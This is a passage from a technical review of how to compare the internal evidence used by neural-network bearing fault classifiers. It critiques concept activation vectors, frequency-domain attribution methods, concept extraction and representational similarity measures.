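Even when separation succeeds, the result can depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues looked for pairs of vectors, one in each of two layers, that would change the network in the same way for every input. They proved that such pairs exist only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with the period of the first vector. The usual nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero, doesn't meet this condition. Adding 1 to a unit with a value of 3 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to a unit with a value of −3 has no effect, so no fixed vector in the next layer can reproduce both results.

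The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion drawn from a concept score. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small network on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they control how each class depends on each concept. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers separated the concept with over 93% accuracy in both. In 158 of 690 combinations of concept and class on Elements, the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the influence in the rest. The same was true of 13 of 96 combinations in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

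The bearing study tested only one layer per network. This is a bigger problem when comparing two designs, because the last hidden layers of a ResNet and a DenseNet may not represent the same stage of processing. The network with the higher concept score at that layer might have the lower score a few layers earlier.

A CAV can also be entangled, meaning that it represents more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this by training a second network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" now had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to be using colour. Perfect accuracy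 shows that the network did not need red, but red might still have raised its confidence.

The same error can occur with bearing data. If every outer-ring recording in the training data has a similar ringing pitch, a network may represent the strike rate and the pitch along nearly the same direction. The strike-rate CAV would then have a high score even if the output depended mainly on pitch. Varying the pitch in the simulation helps only if the network represents the two properties separately.

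The simulation could introduce its own entanglement. When strikes are equally strong, a signal with more strikes per second has more vibration energy. If the random strike rates in the negative set are mostly above the BPFO, the outer-ring CAV will partly represent lower energy. Researchers could check for this by building separate CAVs for energy and pitch and measuring the angles between all the vectors.

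Nicolson and colleagues found that opposite concepts can have similar CAVs. When they used images without vascular structures as negatives for both concepts, the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the CAV for regular structures had zero or negative similarity with that of every other concept. They suspect that the shared negative set caused this, and they judged the resulting TCAV scores uninterpretable.

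The position of the concept in the input can also matter. On a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs built from stripes on the left had high scores, but CAVs built from stripes on the right often had scores that did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. To detect this dependence, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV by position and calculate its length at each one. In a one-dimensional fault classifier, this would show which parts of the segment contribute most to the score. The method works only in layers that keep positions separate, before the network averages over them.

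For vibration, position means the point in the cycle at which the segment begins, which should not affect the diagnosis. A researcher could build one CAV from simulated signals whose first strike comes at the start and another from signals whose first strike comes half a cycle later. If the two CAVs' scores differed, the network would be responding to the timing of individual bursts as well as to their rate.

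### Directions that follow the concept

Some false results arise because the linear classifier picks the direction that best separates two sets of examples, which may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to distractors, meaning anything in the activations unrelated to the concept.

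An example with two units shows how this can reverse a score. Let the first unit's activation be c + n, where c is 1 if the signal has the correct strike rate and 0 if it doesn't, and n is vibration from the rest of the machine. Let the second unit's activation be n alone. A classifier can subtract the second from the first to recover c exactly, so its weights, and therefore the CAV, point along (1, −1). Changing the strike rate, however, moves the activations along (1, 0). If the outer-ring logit has weights (1, 2), the two directions give opposite answers:

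- along the classifier's direction, the sensitivity is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1;
- along the concept's own direction, it is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = +1.

The correct strike rate really does raise the outer-ring score here, and the usual CAV has the wrong sign.

Pahde and colleagues instead ask which direction best predicts the activations from the concept label t:

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

For a concept that is either present or absent, this pattern-based CAV points from the mean activation of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones. In the example above, the noise averages out and h points along (1, 0).

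They tested the method on image networks with concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They took the difference in activations between an image with the concept and the same image without it as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier-based ones, though they separated the examples less well, as expected. High separability is therefore evidence that the activations contain the concept, but a poor guide to whether the CAV points in the right direction.

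The correction suits the bearing simulation, where resonance, decay and noise vary in the same way in both sets and should therefore cancel in the difference of means. But anything that differs on average between the sets, such as signal energy, remains in the CAV. The method also finds no direction when the positive examples form a circle around the negatives, because the two means coincide.

### Significance tests with random concepts

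Kim and colleagues' t-test is a weak safeguard against meaningless CAVs because it checks only whether the average score over many repeats differs from 50%. With 500 repeats and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 0.45 points, so even an average of 51% would be significant.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on pairs that should be unrelated, such as texture for the class "great white shark" and colour for the class "apron". Every pair came out significant. They chose the pairs by intuition, so the network may have responded to a few of these concepts, but the result suggests that the test would find almost any concept significant.

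Their alternative is a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the concept examples, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, compute its score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled concepts whose scores are at least as far from 50% as the real concept's score. On the same pairs, this test gave false positives in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture. After correction for multiple testing, it gave none.

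If concept scores were computed at a linear last layer using logits, the permutation test could never give a significant result. Every shuffled concept would also score 0 or 100%, as far from 50% as possible, so the p-value would always be 1.

Repeating the calculation makes the score more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negative examples. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because its sign can flip however precisely the CAV is estimated. Averaging the scores of several independent runs makes the variance inversely proportional to the number of runs, so they recommend many runs with modest example sets.

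To measure the size of an effect as well as its sign, Pfau and colleagues move the activations a fixed distance α along the CAV and record the change in the class probability:

s(x) = p_c(a + αv) − p_c(a), where v has length 1

Moving along the concept direction can raise a class's probability over a short distance but lower it over a longer one. For recording A in the earlier table, the sensitivity was positive. If the last layer is linear, a step of 1 raises the outer-ring probability from 0.90 to 0.915, but a step of 2 lowers it to 0.850, because the inner-ring logit rises twice as fast as the outer-ring logit and its effect eventually dominates.

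Pfau and colleagues compared the two measures on a network trained with images of lymph nodes in which they had increased the contrast of cancerous tissue. They changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how each prediction changed. The finite step ranked 92% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity, compared with 45% for the gradient, which is about chance. On images of clothing with artificial textures, the gap was smaller, at 64% to 53%. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe whole classes, and ranking single images is a harder task.

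### Concept effects that change direction after retraining

The retraining baseline applies to concept scores as much as to predictions. No published bearing study seems to have measured it for concept scores, but Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) did so for heart recordings in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*. Like vibration signals, these are long one-dimensional recordings in which the timing of repeated events matters.

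They trained a small residual network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second windows from 84 recordings of about a day each. They kept the test patients separate from the training patients, which corresponds to a bearing-wise split, and reported an AUROC of 97.6%. The three concepts were irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at three depths in the network, comparing 200 CAVs per test with 200 more trained on randomly labelled examples.

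Irregular timing is part of what defines atrial fibrillation, so a concept activation vector (CAV) for irregular timing might just represent the diagnosis. To control for this, every CAV was rebuilt from windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies of the network with new seeds and repeated the controlled test. The new seeds changed the starting weights and the order of the data. In the table, a plus means moving towards the concept made the network more likely to report atrial fibrillation, a minus means it made the network less likely to do so, and "n.s." means no significant effect.

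| Concept | Depth | Original | Four retrained copies | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, n.s. | Reverses |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | n.s., +, n.s., + | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + | Reverses |
| Abnormal beats | Final | + | n.s., +, +, + | Inconclusive |
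| Rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + | Reverses |
| Rhythm change | Middle | n.s. | −, −, −, − | Replicates |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | n.s., −, +, + | Reverses |

Jennah and colleagues count three effects as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. Their rule for replication requires a significant effect in all five networks, and the rhythm-change concept at middle depth doesn't meet it. Applied strictly, the rule gives two replications and three inconclusive results.

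The rule also favors reversals over replications, because one copy that significantly disagrees with the original is enough for a reversal, while a replication requires all five networks to agree. This matters less here because at least two copies disagreed with the original in all four reversals, and three did in two of them. If each network's direction were a coin toss, all five would agree one time in 16, so the two unanimous results are encouraging but not conclusive.

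The results at the final depth need extra caution. Jennah and colleagues took those activations just before the network averages over positions and classifies the window. Averaging is linear, so if the classifier after it is a single linear layer, every CAV at that depth must score 0 or 100%, and a small change in one inner product could switch a score from one to the other.

The study's significance test compares the average scores of real and random CAVs. With 200 of each, it can detect very small differences, so some of the reversals may be between effects too weak to matter. The study covers one architecture and one dataset, and controlling for the diagnosis doesn't remove other differences between patients. Five copies are enough to show that a concept effect can reverse, but too few to estimate how often. The reversals also suggest that any conclusion from one trained DenseNet and one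 trained ResNet might not hold for other trained copies of the same models.

### A checklist for concept scores

A comparison of two fault classifiers by their concept scores should include these checks:

1. **Held-out separability.** Test each CAV's classifier on new simulated signals, including some with resonances outside the range used to build it. Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy. Below the chosen threshold, record that the test failed, not that the concept is absent.
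2. **Random concepts.** Compare each score with scores from shuffled labels. For the Paderborn bearings, also try a fixed rate of 100 strikes a second, which matches neither ring at either shaft speed. If the network responds to it as strongly as to the BPFO, the effect is not specific to the fault.
3. **Several layers.** Test at least three, and leave out any that only linear steps separate from the output. Report all the results, including those that disagree.
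4. **Several seeds.** Train at least six copies of each design. Six directions chosen by coin toss would all agree one time in 32, which meets the usual 5% threshold, whereas five would not.
5. **Effect size as well as sign.** Report the change in class probability for a stated step along the CAV, and use more than one step length.

Comparing two designs on real damage at both Paderborn speeds, with six seeds, three layers and 30 sets of simulated examples, would require 4,320 CAVs, not counting those fitted to shuffled labels. That is feasible if each CAV is a difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that their version, which points in the same direction as a pattern-based CAV, was on average 46 times faster to compute than a CAV from the usual classifier.

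## Locating the signal components each model uses

A concept test can check only the properties that a researcher names in advance, such as impacts at the BPFO. Attribution scores every part of the recording, so it can reveal a component that nobody thought to test. Its usefulness for vibration signals depends heavily on how the researcher divides them into parts.

### From single samples to frequencies

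Scoring individual samples reveals little about which signal components a network uses. A quarter-second Paderborn segment has 16,000 samples, and each means little alone. Changing one sample adds a tiny click to the recording. A click contains all frequencies equally, so nobody can link its effect on the output to a particular pitch or strike rate. At best, high scores cluster around the bursts of ringing, but they would do so whether the network measures the time between bursts or recognises the shape of a single burst.

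*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a solution that requires no retraining. Let T be a transform that turns a signal x into its spectrum z, and let T⁻¹ be its inverse. Placing T⁻¹ in front of a network f gives a new function:

f̃(z) = f(T⁻¹z)

The outputs are the same as before, but the input is now a spectrum, so an attribution method can score frequencies instead of samples. If the method multiplies each input value by its gradient, the score of frequency k is

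R_k = z_k Σₙ (T⁻¹)ₙₖ ∂f/∂xₙ

The frequency scores R_k sum to Σₙ xₙ ∂f/∂xₙ, the same total as the sample scores, so the transform only changes how the importance is distributed. For a network that responds to a steady 3,400 Hz tone, the sample scores would be spread along the whole segment, while the frequency scores would have a single peak.

Integrated gradients is a common refinement. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference signal, often all zeros, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two signals. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that applying integrated gradients directly to Fourier frequencies is equivalent to using the inspection layer. It also describes a useful check: feeding in pure tones and comparing the scores with the known frequency response of the network's filters.

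### An early version for the envelope spectrum

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, moved attribution into the envelope spectrum, where engineers look for the fault frequencies. They write the signal as an envelope multiplied by an oscillation:

x(t) = A(t) cos θ(t)

A(t) is the envelope, or outline, of the bursts, and θ(t) is the phase of the ringing inside them. The transform uses the spectrum of A(t) as the new input and stores θ(t) unchanged. Its inverse rebuilds the envelope and multiplies it by cos θ(t). With the phase fixed, applying the inverse is equivalent to adding one linear layer at the front of the network.

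Because the phase is fixed, the envelope map also can't show whether a network uses the pitch of the ringing, which is the rate at which θ(t) advances. A network that recognises bursts by their pitch could still have a high score at the BPFO, because removing the BPFO component from the envelope would flatten the bursts.

The study compared a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (FCN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a signal step by step. All three learned to separate healthy Paderborn bearings from bearings with artificial outer-ring damage at 1500 rpm. The researchers then tested them on real outer-ring damage, first at the same speed and then at 900 rpm. The baseline was a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the BPFO and its multiples. The table gives precision (the share of fault reports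 that are correct) and recall (the share of faults detected).

| Model | Training data | Real damage | Real damage, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| FCN | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

The networks almost tie on the training data and differ widely on real damage. To find out whether attribution could have predicted this, Decker and colleagues measured how much importance falls on the frequencies an engineer would check. Let φᵢ be the score of envelope frequency i, and let I contain the BPFO and ten harmonics, each with a margin of 2%. The informative attribution share is

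IAS = Σ_(i∈I) |φᵢ| / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

A second measure compares squared scores inside and outside I, in decibels:

ISNR = 10 log₁₀ ( Σ_(i∈I) φᵢ² / Σ_(i∉I) φᵢ² )

They computed both with four attribution methods on 200 training signals that each network had classified as faulty. On faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the CNN scored highest, followed by the LSTM and then the FCN. Recall on real damage followed the same order, so the scores from artificial damage predicted which of the three nearly tied networks would detect real damage best.

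This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three networks would match one time in six, and the study compared only one trained network of each kind. All the healthy signals in the Paderborn data come from six bearings, so those in the tests probably came from bearings also used in training, which would raise precision more than recall.

All three networks had much lower scores on faults that the envelope rule missed, and the ISNR was negative there. The researchers concluded that the networks detect these faults by other characteristics. However, the rule misses a fault when the envelope has little energy at the BPFO, and integrated gradients multiplies each component's gradient by the component's size, so even a network that treated every signal the same way would have lower scores on these faults. A negative ISNR is also weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion. At 1500 rpm, the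 frequencies in I cover only about 200 Hz of a 32,000 Hz range, so evenly spread scores would give an IAS of about 0.6% and an ISNR of about −22 decibels. A network with an ISNR of −5 decibels would still be concentrating heavily on the fault frequency.

### Separating the ringing from the strike rate

An ordinary spectrum shows mainly the pitch of the ringing, and an envelope spectrum shows the strike rate, but neither shows which ringing goes with which rate. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a cyclic-spectral map, which shows the two together. One axis is the carrier frequency f, here the pitch of the ringing, and the other is the modulation frequency α, the rate at which the power at that pitch rises and falls. An outer-ring fault that rings at 2.87 kHz produces a spot at f = 2.87 kHz and α = 107.55 Hz, while a steady tone lies at α = 0.

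(The paper's text swaps the labels "carrier" and "modulation" in places, including its list of CWRU components. The values make the meaning clear, because the strike rates are in hertz and the resonances in kilohertz.)

The method has five steps:

1. Compute the spectrum of short overlapping windows of the signal, which is called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), and store its phases.
2. Square the magnitudes to get the power at each frequency over time.
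3. At each frequency, take the Fourier transform of the power along the time axis. This gives the map: CS(f, α) = ∫ |STFT(f, t)|² e^(−i2παt) dt.
4. Place the inverse of these steps, including the stored phases, in front of the trained network.
5. Replace parts of the map with values from other signals and use Shapley values to divide the change in the class score among the parts.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the n parts of the map. Let v(S) be the average output when the parts in a set S keep their original values and the rest come from other signals, measured relative to the average output over the data. The score of part i is

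ψᵢ = Σ_S [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S without part i, and s is the number of parts in S. In words, the method restores the parts one at a time, records how much part i adds, and averages over every possible order.

The absence of a component can be informative, so a classifier can be more likely to label a signal healthy when it has no ringing where an outer-ring fault usually produces it.

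Two networks can have the same Shapley scores and still follow different rules. Suppose a signal has two components, A and B, and the outer-ring output is either 0 or 1.

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both components are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

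Only the first network would still recognise the fault if a different housing suppressed A, even though the two networks' attribution maps would be identical.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated signals with known components. Every class contained the same component (ringing at 1.5 kHz, repeated 50 times a second), and each of the two fault classes also had a component of its own. A CNN reached 99.98% accuracy. In the map, the shared component had no importance and the class-specific ones had the expected signs. However, knowing which components are in the data does not establish which of their properties the network used. The two fault components differed in both pitch and rate (2.5 kHz at 100 Hz and 3.5 kHz at 125 Hz), so either property was enough to tell them apart. The row at α = 0 contains the average power at each pitch, so if a network used only average power,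 its importance should be mostly in that row.

On CWRU, the paper used one load and one fault size, cut the recordings into 119 segments per class, and randomly assigned 70% of them to training. Each fault class therefore comes from a single damaged bearing that appears in both the training and test data. The CNN reached 100% accuracy, but the map may describe only how it recognises four recordings. The CNN recognised healthy signals largely by a steady 360 Hz vibration. The paper attributes this vibration to the shaft frequency times 12 rolling elements, but the bearing has nine, so it may have another source.

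The cyclic-spectral map resolved some ambiguities in ordinary frequency attribution. The inner-ring and ball faults both produce resonance at around 3.3 to 3.5 kHz, and frequency attribution gave that range both positive and negative scores for the inner-ring class. The map separated the two components by their modulation.

The comparison between architectures used one outer-ring signal with two components, which ring at 2.87 kHz and 3.4 kHz and are both modulated at the BPFO.

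| Model | Outer-ring probability | 2.87 kHz component | 3.4 kHz component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 69.0% | Almost no importance | Some importance |
| Transformer | 100% | Weak | Clear |
| ResNet | 100% | Clear | Clear |

The transformer and the ResNet gave the same answer with the same confidence, but the transformer drew mainly on one component and the ResNet on both. This illustrates how equal outputs can come from different evidence, but it covers only one signal and one trained model of each kind, with no retraining baseline. The two models also did not perform equally on the whole test set, where the ResNet did best.

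Both components have the same strike rate, so the maps are consistent with both networks using the BPFO but detecting it in different resonance bands. The ResNet's map doesn't show whether the network needs both components or could classify the fault from either one alone.

The transformer's map had faint scores in regions where the signal has no component. Chen and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism makes its attributions unstable. Another possible cause is the artificial signals from step 5. Mixing parts of several maps can produce combinations that no machine would generate, and even negative power. The phases still come from the original recording. Two networks may respond differently to such signals even if they treat real ones alike.

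### Frequency bands from clustered activations

A Shapley map explains one signal at a time. CENDRe, the automatic concept-extraction method by Holzapfel and colleagues, looks for patterns that recur across a dataset. It works as follows:

1. At each time step, it joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.
2. It groups these vectors into 50 small clusters, then merges the clusters into between two and ten concepts. It chooses the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups.
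3. It scores how strongly a concept is present at a time step. With z as the activation vector, the score is 1/(1 + ‖z − μ‖) for the nearest cluster centre μ, minus the average of the same expression over the centres of all other concepts.
4. It places an inverse Fourier transform in front of the network and calculates how much the presence score would rise if the power at each frequency rose by a small percentage. The positive values form the concept's frequency mask.
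5. It calculates the same sensitivity for each class score, multiplies it by the mask at every frequency, and adds up the products. The average over signals, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the concept's importance for that class.

Step 5 measures overlap, so if a concept and a class score both respond to power at 2 kHz, the concept has a high importance even if the class score's 2 kHz information comes from other activations. A high importance is therefore weaker evidence of a decision feature than it appears.

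#### Tests with known answers

Holzapfel and colleagues trained three convolutional designs with 11 seeds each: an 18-layer ResNet, a 121-layer DenseNet and InceptionTime, which applies filters of several lengths in parallel. One family of synthetic datasets had class-specific shapes at random times, and another had class-specific peaks in narrow frequency bands, such as 70–75 Hz for one class and 170–175 Hz for the other. Some versions added a third band that was equally common in both classes and so did not help distinguish them.

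They used two quality scores, each with a maximum of 1. For the concept that best matches each planted pattern, representation correctness measures how much of that concept's mask lies in the right place. Importance correctness measures whether the high-importance concepts are the ones that match planted patterns.

| Planted patterns | Representation correctness | Importance correctness |
|---|---|---|
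| Shapes in time | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| Frequency bands | 0.510 | 0.792 |

ECLAD-ts, an older method that works only in the time domain, located the shapes better (0.741) but did worse on importance (0.556). The value of 0.510 is hard to interpret without a chance level. The scoring also counts the absence of a band as a pattern. Because the region without a given band covers most of the spectrum, even a diffuse mask can partly match it.

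The tests also assume that a network uses the patterns planted in the data. With two classes, a network could detect only one band and treat its absence as evidence for the other class. Holzapfel and colleagues suspect that the networks used only part of some shapes, such as the corners of a square. Low correctness can therefore result from a poor explanation or from the network using a shortcut.

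#### What the seed explains

To check whether the choice of 50 clusters matters, the study varied the number from 11 to 3,200 on four synthetic datasets. On average, the number of clusters explained 2% of the variance in representation correctness, while the seed explained 70%. The design can't show that retraining a network changes its concepts a great deal, despite the seed's large share of the variance.

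Each extraction reused the seed from the network's training, so switching from seed 3 to seed 4 changes both the network's starting weights and the random choices in the extraction, such as the starting points for clustering. If correctness drops, the new network may have learned different features, or the extraction may have described a similar network less well.

Separating the effects of training and extraction requires a crossed design, which runs extraction on every trained network with every extraction seed. Eleven networks and eleven seeds would give 121 results per dataset. Differences between the networks' averages would then measure the effect of training, and differences within one network would measure the effect of extraction. Holzapfel and colleagues needed about 11 seconds per extraction on the ResNet, so all 121 extractions would take around 22 minutes.

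The 0.70 also refers to the variance of a quality score. Two networks could have the same correctness but depend on different bands, or differ in correctness because one mask is more blurred. Comparing fault classifiers would require measuring the bands themselves.

#### The same bands in two designs

For real bearing data, the paper shows results for individual networks. On CWRU, one of InceptionTime's concepts peaked sharply at about 2,000 Hz at the drive end, and two others had weaker activity at around 800–1,000 Hz. These bands are far above the BPFO and BPFI, so they more likely reflect resonances than characteristic fault frequencies, as the paper calls them.

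On the Paderborn dataset, an InceptionTime network and a DenseNet both reached 100% validation accuracy. Their concepts had peaks at the same frequencies, about 0.6, 1.3, 2, 3.4 and 10 kHz, but each network distributed these peaks differently over its three concepts. InceptionTime's first concept was strongest at 0.6 kHz, with similar activity at 2 and 3.4 kHz, and its other two were strongest at 1.3 kHz. The DenseNet had one concept with its largest peak at 3.4 kHz, one with a sharp peak at 1.3 kHz, and one with equal peaks at 0.6 and 1.3 kHz.

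This is the most direct published sign that two equally accurate fault classifiers of different design respond to the same parts of the spectrum, but the shared peaks could simply reflect where the test rig vibrates most strongly. The mask measures the effect of a percentage change in power, so its values grow with signal strength at each frequency, and even two networks with very different weights could have peaks in the same places. Computing the masks for untrained copies of both networks would test this. If the same peaks appeared, they would reflect the recordings and not what the networks had learned.

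Each network was also trained with only one seed, and the paper doesn't report a bearing-wise split, so the networks could share resonance bands because both recognise individual bearings. The masks are also a poor guide to strike rates. In an ordinary spectrum, a strike rate appears as the spacing between peaks around a resonance. Each Paderborn segment lasted 78 milliseconds, so frequencies in its spectrum are 12.8 Hz apart. The plots average over five of these frequencies, or 64 Hz, which is wider than the 46 Hz spacing of an outer-ring fault at 900 rpm.

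CENDRe doesn't cover transformers, because it relies on a property of convolutional networks: when a pattern moves in time, the activations move with it.

The two methods also highlight different frequencies in the CWRU data. CENDRe's strongest drive-end band was at 2 kHz, while the fault components that Chen and colleagues identified at the same end ring mostly between 2.7 and 3.5 kHz. The networks, inputs and attribution methods all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

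### Differences caused by the attribution method

An attribution method can work well on one architecture and poorly on another, so a difference between a ResNet's map and a transformer's may come from the method rather than from the evidence each model uses. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this problem is for image classifiers by applying 13 methods to eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 photographs with known object outlines.

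One test checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in the box around the object. A random point falls in the box 61% of the time. Another test, max-sensitivity, measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better. The table shows some results for a ResNet-50 and a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Method | In the box, ResNet | In the box, transformer | Max-sensitivity, ResNet | Max-sensitivity, transformer |
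|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 17.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Occlusion and RISE cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their average gradients. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a ratio of higher-order derivatives. In a transformer, where every position can affect every other, the denominator of that ratio can come close to zero. When it does, the weights become very large and unstable. Someone comparing a ResNet and a transformer with Grad-CAM++ would then see a large difference and could easily mistake it for a difference in the evidence the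 models use.

The methods' rankings on different networks were only weakly correlated. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network and 0 no relationship. Between the ResNet and a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation, it was 0.17. A method that works best on CNNs therefore cannot be assumed to work well on transformers.

Grad-CAM results also depend on the implementation. When Nishankar and colleagues reran the method on the same transformer with different software and a different target layer, its average max-sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94. Reporting only that a fault-diagnosis study "used Grad-CAM" therefore omits details that can change the result.

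The box test can give an accurate map a bad score, because a network may really use the background and its map would then miss the object. Part of the gap between the ResNet and the transformer could therefore be a real difference in evidence. The benchmark also tested faithfulness directly, by altering pixels and checking whether the output changed as the map predicted, but the values were near zero for every method and could not separate them. No equivalent benchmark seems to exist for vibration signals. Although the figures may not carry over to them, the warning applies to the cyclic-spectral comparison, where the same method produced a clean map for the ResNet and a noisier one for the transformer.

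### A procedure for comparing frequency profiles

A fair comparison has to separate differences in the evidence the models use from differences caused by retraining, attribution and plotting choices. The following steps mostly achieve this.

The comparison needs signals that both models classify correctly, from bearings that neither has trained on. Each segment must be long enough to contain the rhythm of repeated fault strikes. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, a CNN, a ResNet, a transformer and an LSTM variant all scored between 97.3 and 98.2% on Paderborn segments of 1,024 samples. These segments last 16 milliseconds, only about 1.2 times the interval between outer-ring strikes, so the networks probably used the shape of the ringing, and no profile could show them using a strike rate. A segment covering ten outer-ring strikes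 at 900 rpm would last about 220 milliseconds.

Attributions for the two models should explain the same quantity and use the same reference signals. The outer-ring logit minus the inner-ring logit is a good choice of quantity. A probability is less suitable because near 100% it barely responds to small changes, which can make gradients tiny and noisy.

The bands should be fixed beforehand. On a cyclic-spectral map, they could be blocks 250 Hz wide along the carrier axis, combined with narrow ranges around the BPFO, the BPFI, the shaft frequency and zero on the modulation axis. Wide bands make maps look alike, and a single band covering everything would make any two models match perfectly. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) compared attribution methods on CWRU and found that their maps generally became more similar as the patches became coarser. Reporting results for two band widths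 guards against this effect.

**Turn the scores into profiles and measure the distance.** For each signal, divide the absolute score of every band by the total, so that the values p_k add up to 1. If the second model's profile is q_k, the distance is

D = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

The distance between two profiles is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no band in common. It should be computed for each signal and then averaged over bearings, because two models can have the same average profile while using different bands on each recording. Absolute values discard the signs, so the comparison should also include how often the signs of the main bands disagree.

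**Subtracting the retraining baseline.** This comparison requires at least six trained copies of each design. It uses the formula for the excess E and the permutation test given earlier, with D in place of the disagreement rate. In an invented example, a transformer's profile is 0.10 for the 2.87 kHz component, 0.70 for the 3.4 kHz component and 0.20 for everything else, while a ResNet's is 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The distance between them is 0.30. If pairs of one transformer and one ResNet average 0.30, pairs of transformers 0.27 and pairs of ResNets 0.25, the excess is only 0.04, because most of the apparent difference between the designs also occurs between copies of the same design.

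An excess found by only one kind of attribution may come from the method itself, so the analysis should use both a gradient method, such as integrated gradients, and one that replaces components, such as Shapley values. Any method with random steps also needs several runs on the same trained network, so that its own variation does not count as an effect of training.

The power spectrum of the recordings and the profiles of untrained copies of each network can serve as controls when comparing the two models' profiles. If the trained models are no closer to each other than to these controls, their agreement is little evidence of what they learned.

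Even a small distance that passes every check does not show whether each model needs all its bands or only one, so the last step is to alter the bands in the signal and see which outputs change.

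## Comparing the internal layers of two models

Two networks can depend on the same frequency bands but combine them through different internal steps. Researchers look for such differences by comparing representations, the activations a layer produces over a set of inputs. A representational similarity measure scores how alike two representations are. Researchers can use it without naming a concept in advance or computing an attribution map, but a high score is weak evidence that the networks share decision features unless they choose the inputs carefully.

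### Layers of different width

A researcher can run the same N signals through two networks and compare how a layer in each arranges those signals relative to one another. This works even if the layers differ in size, for example if a ResNet's last hidden layer has 512 units and a transformer's has 768. A researcher can't simply subtract one layer's activations from the other's, because no unit in one layer has an obvious partner in the other.

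Let X be the table of the first layer's activations, with one row per signal and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the second layer. Subtract each column's mean. The product XXᵀ then has N rows and N columns however wide the layer is, and its entry (i, j) is large when signals i and j excite the same units. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing network layers, is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treating each as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula is

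CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

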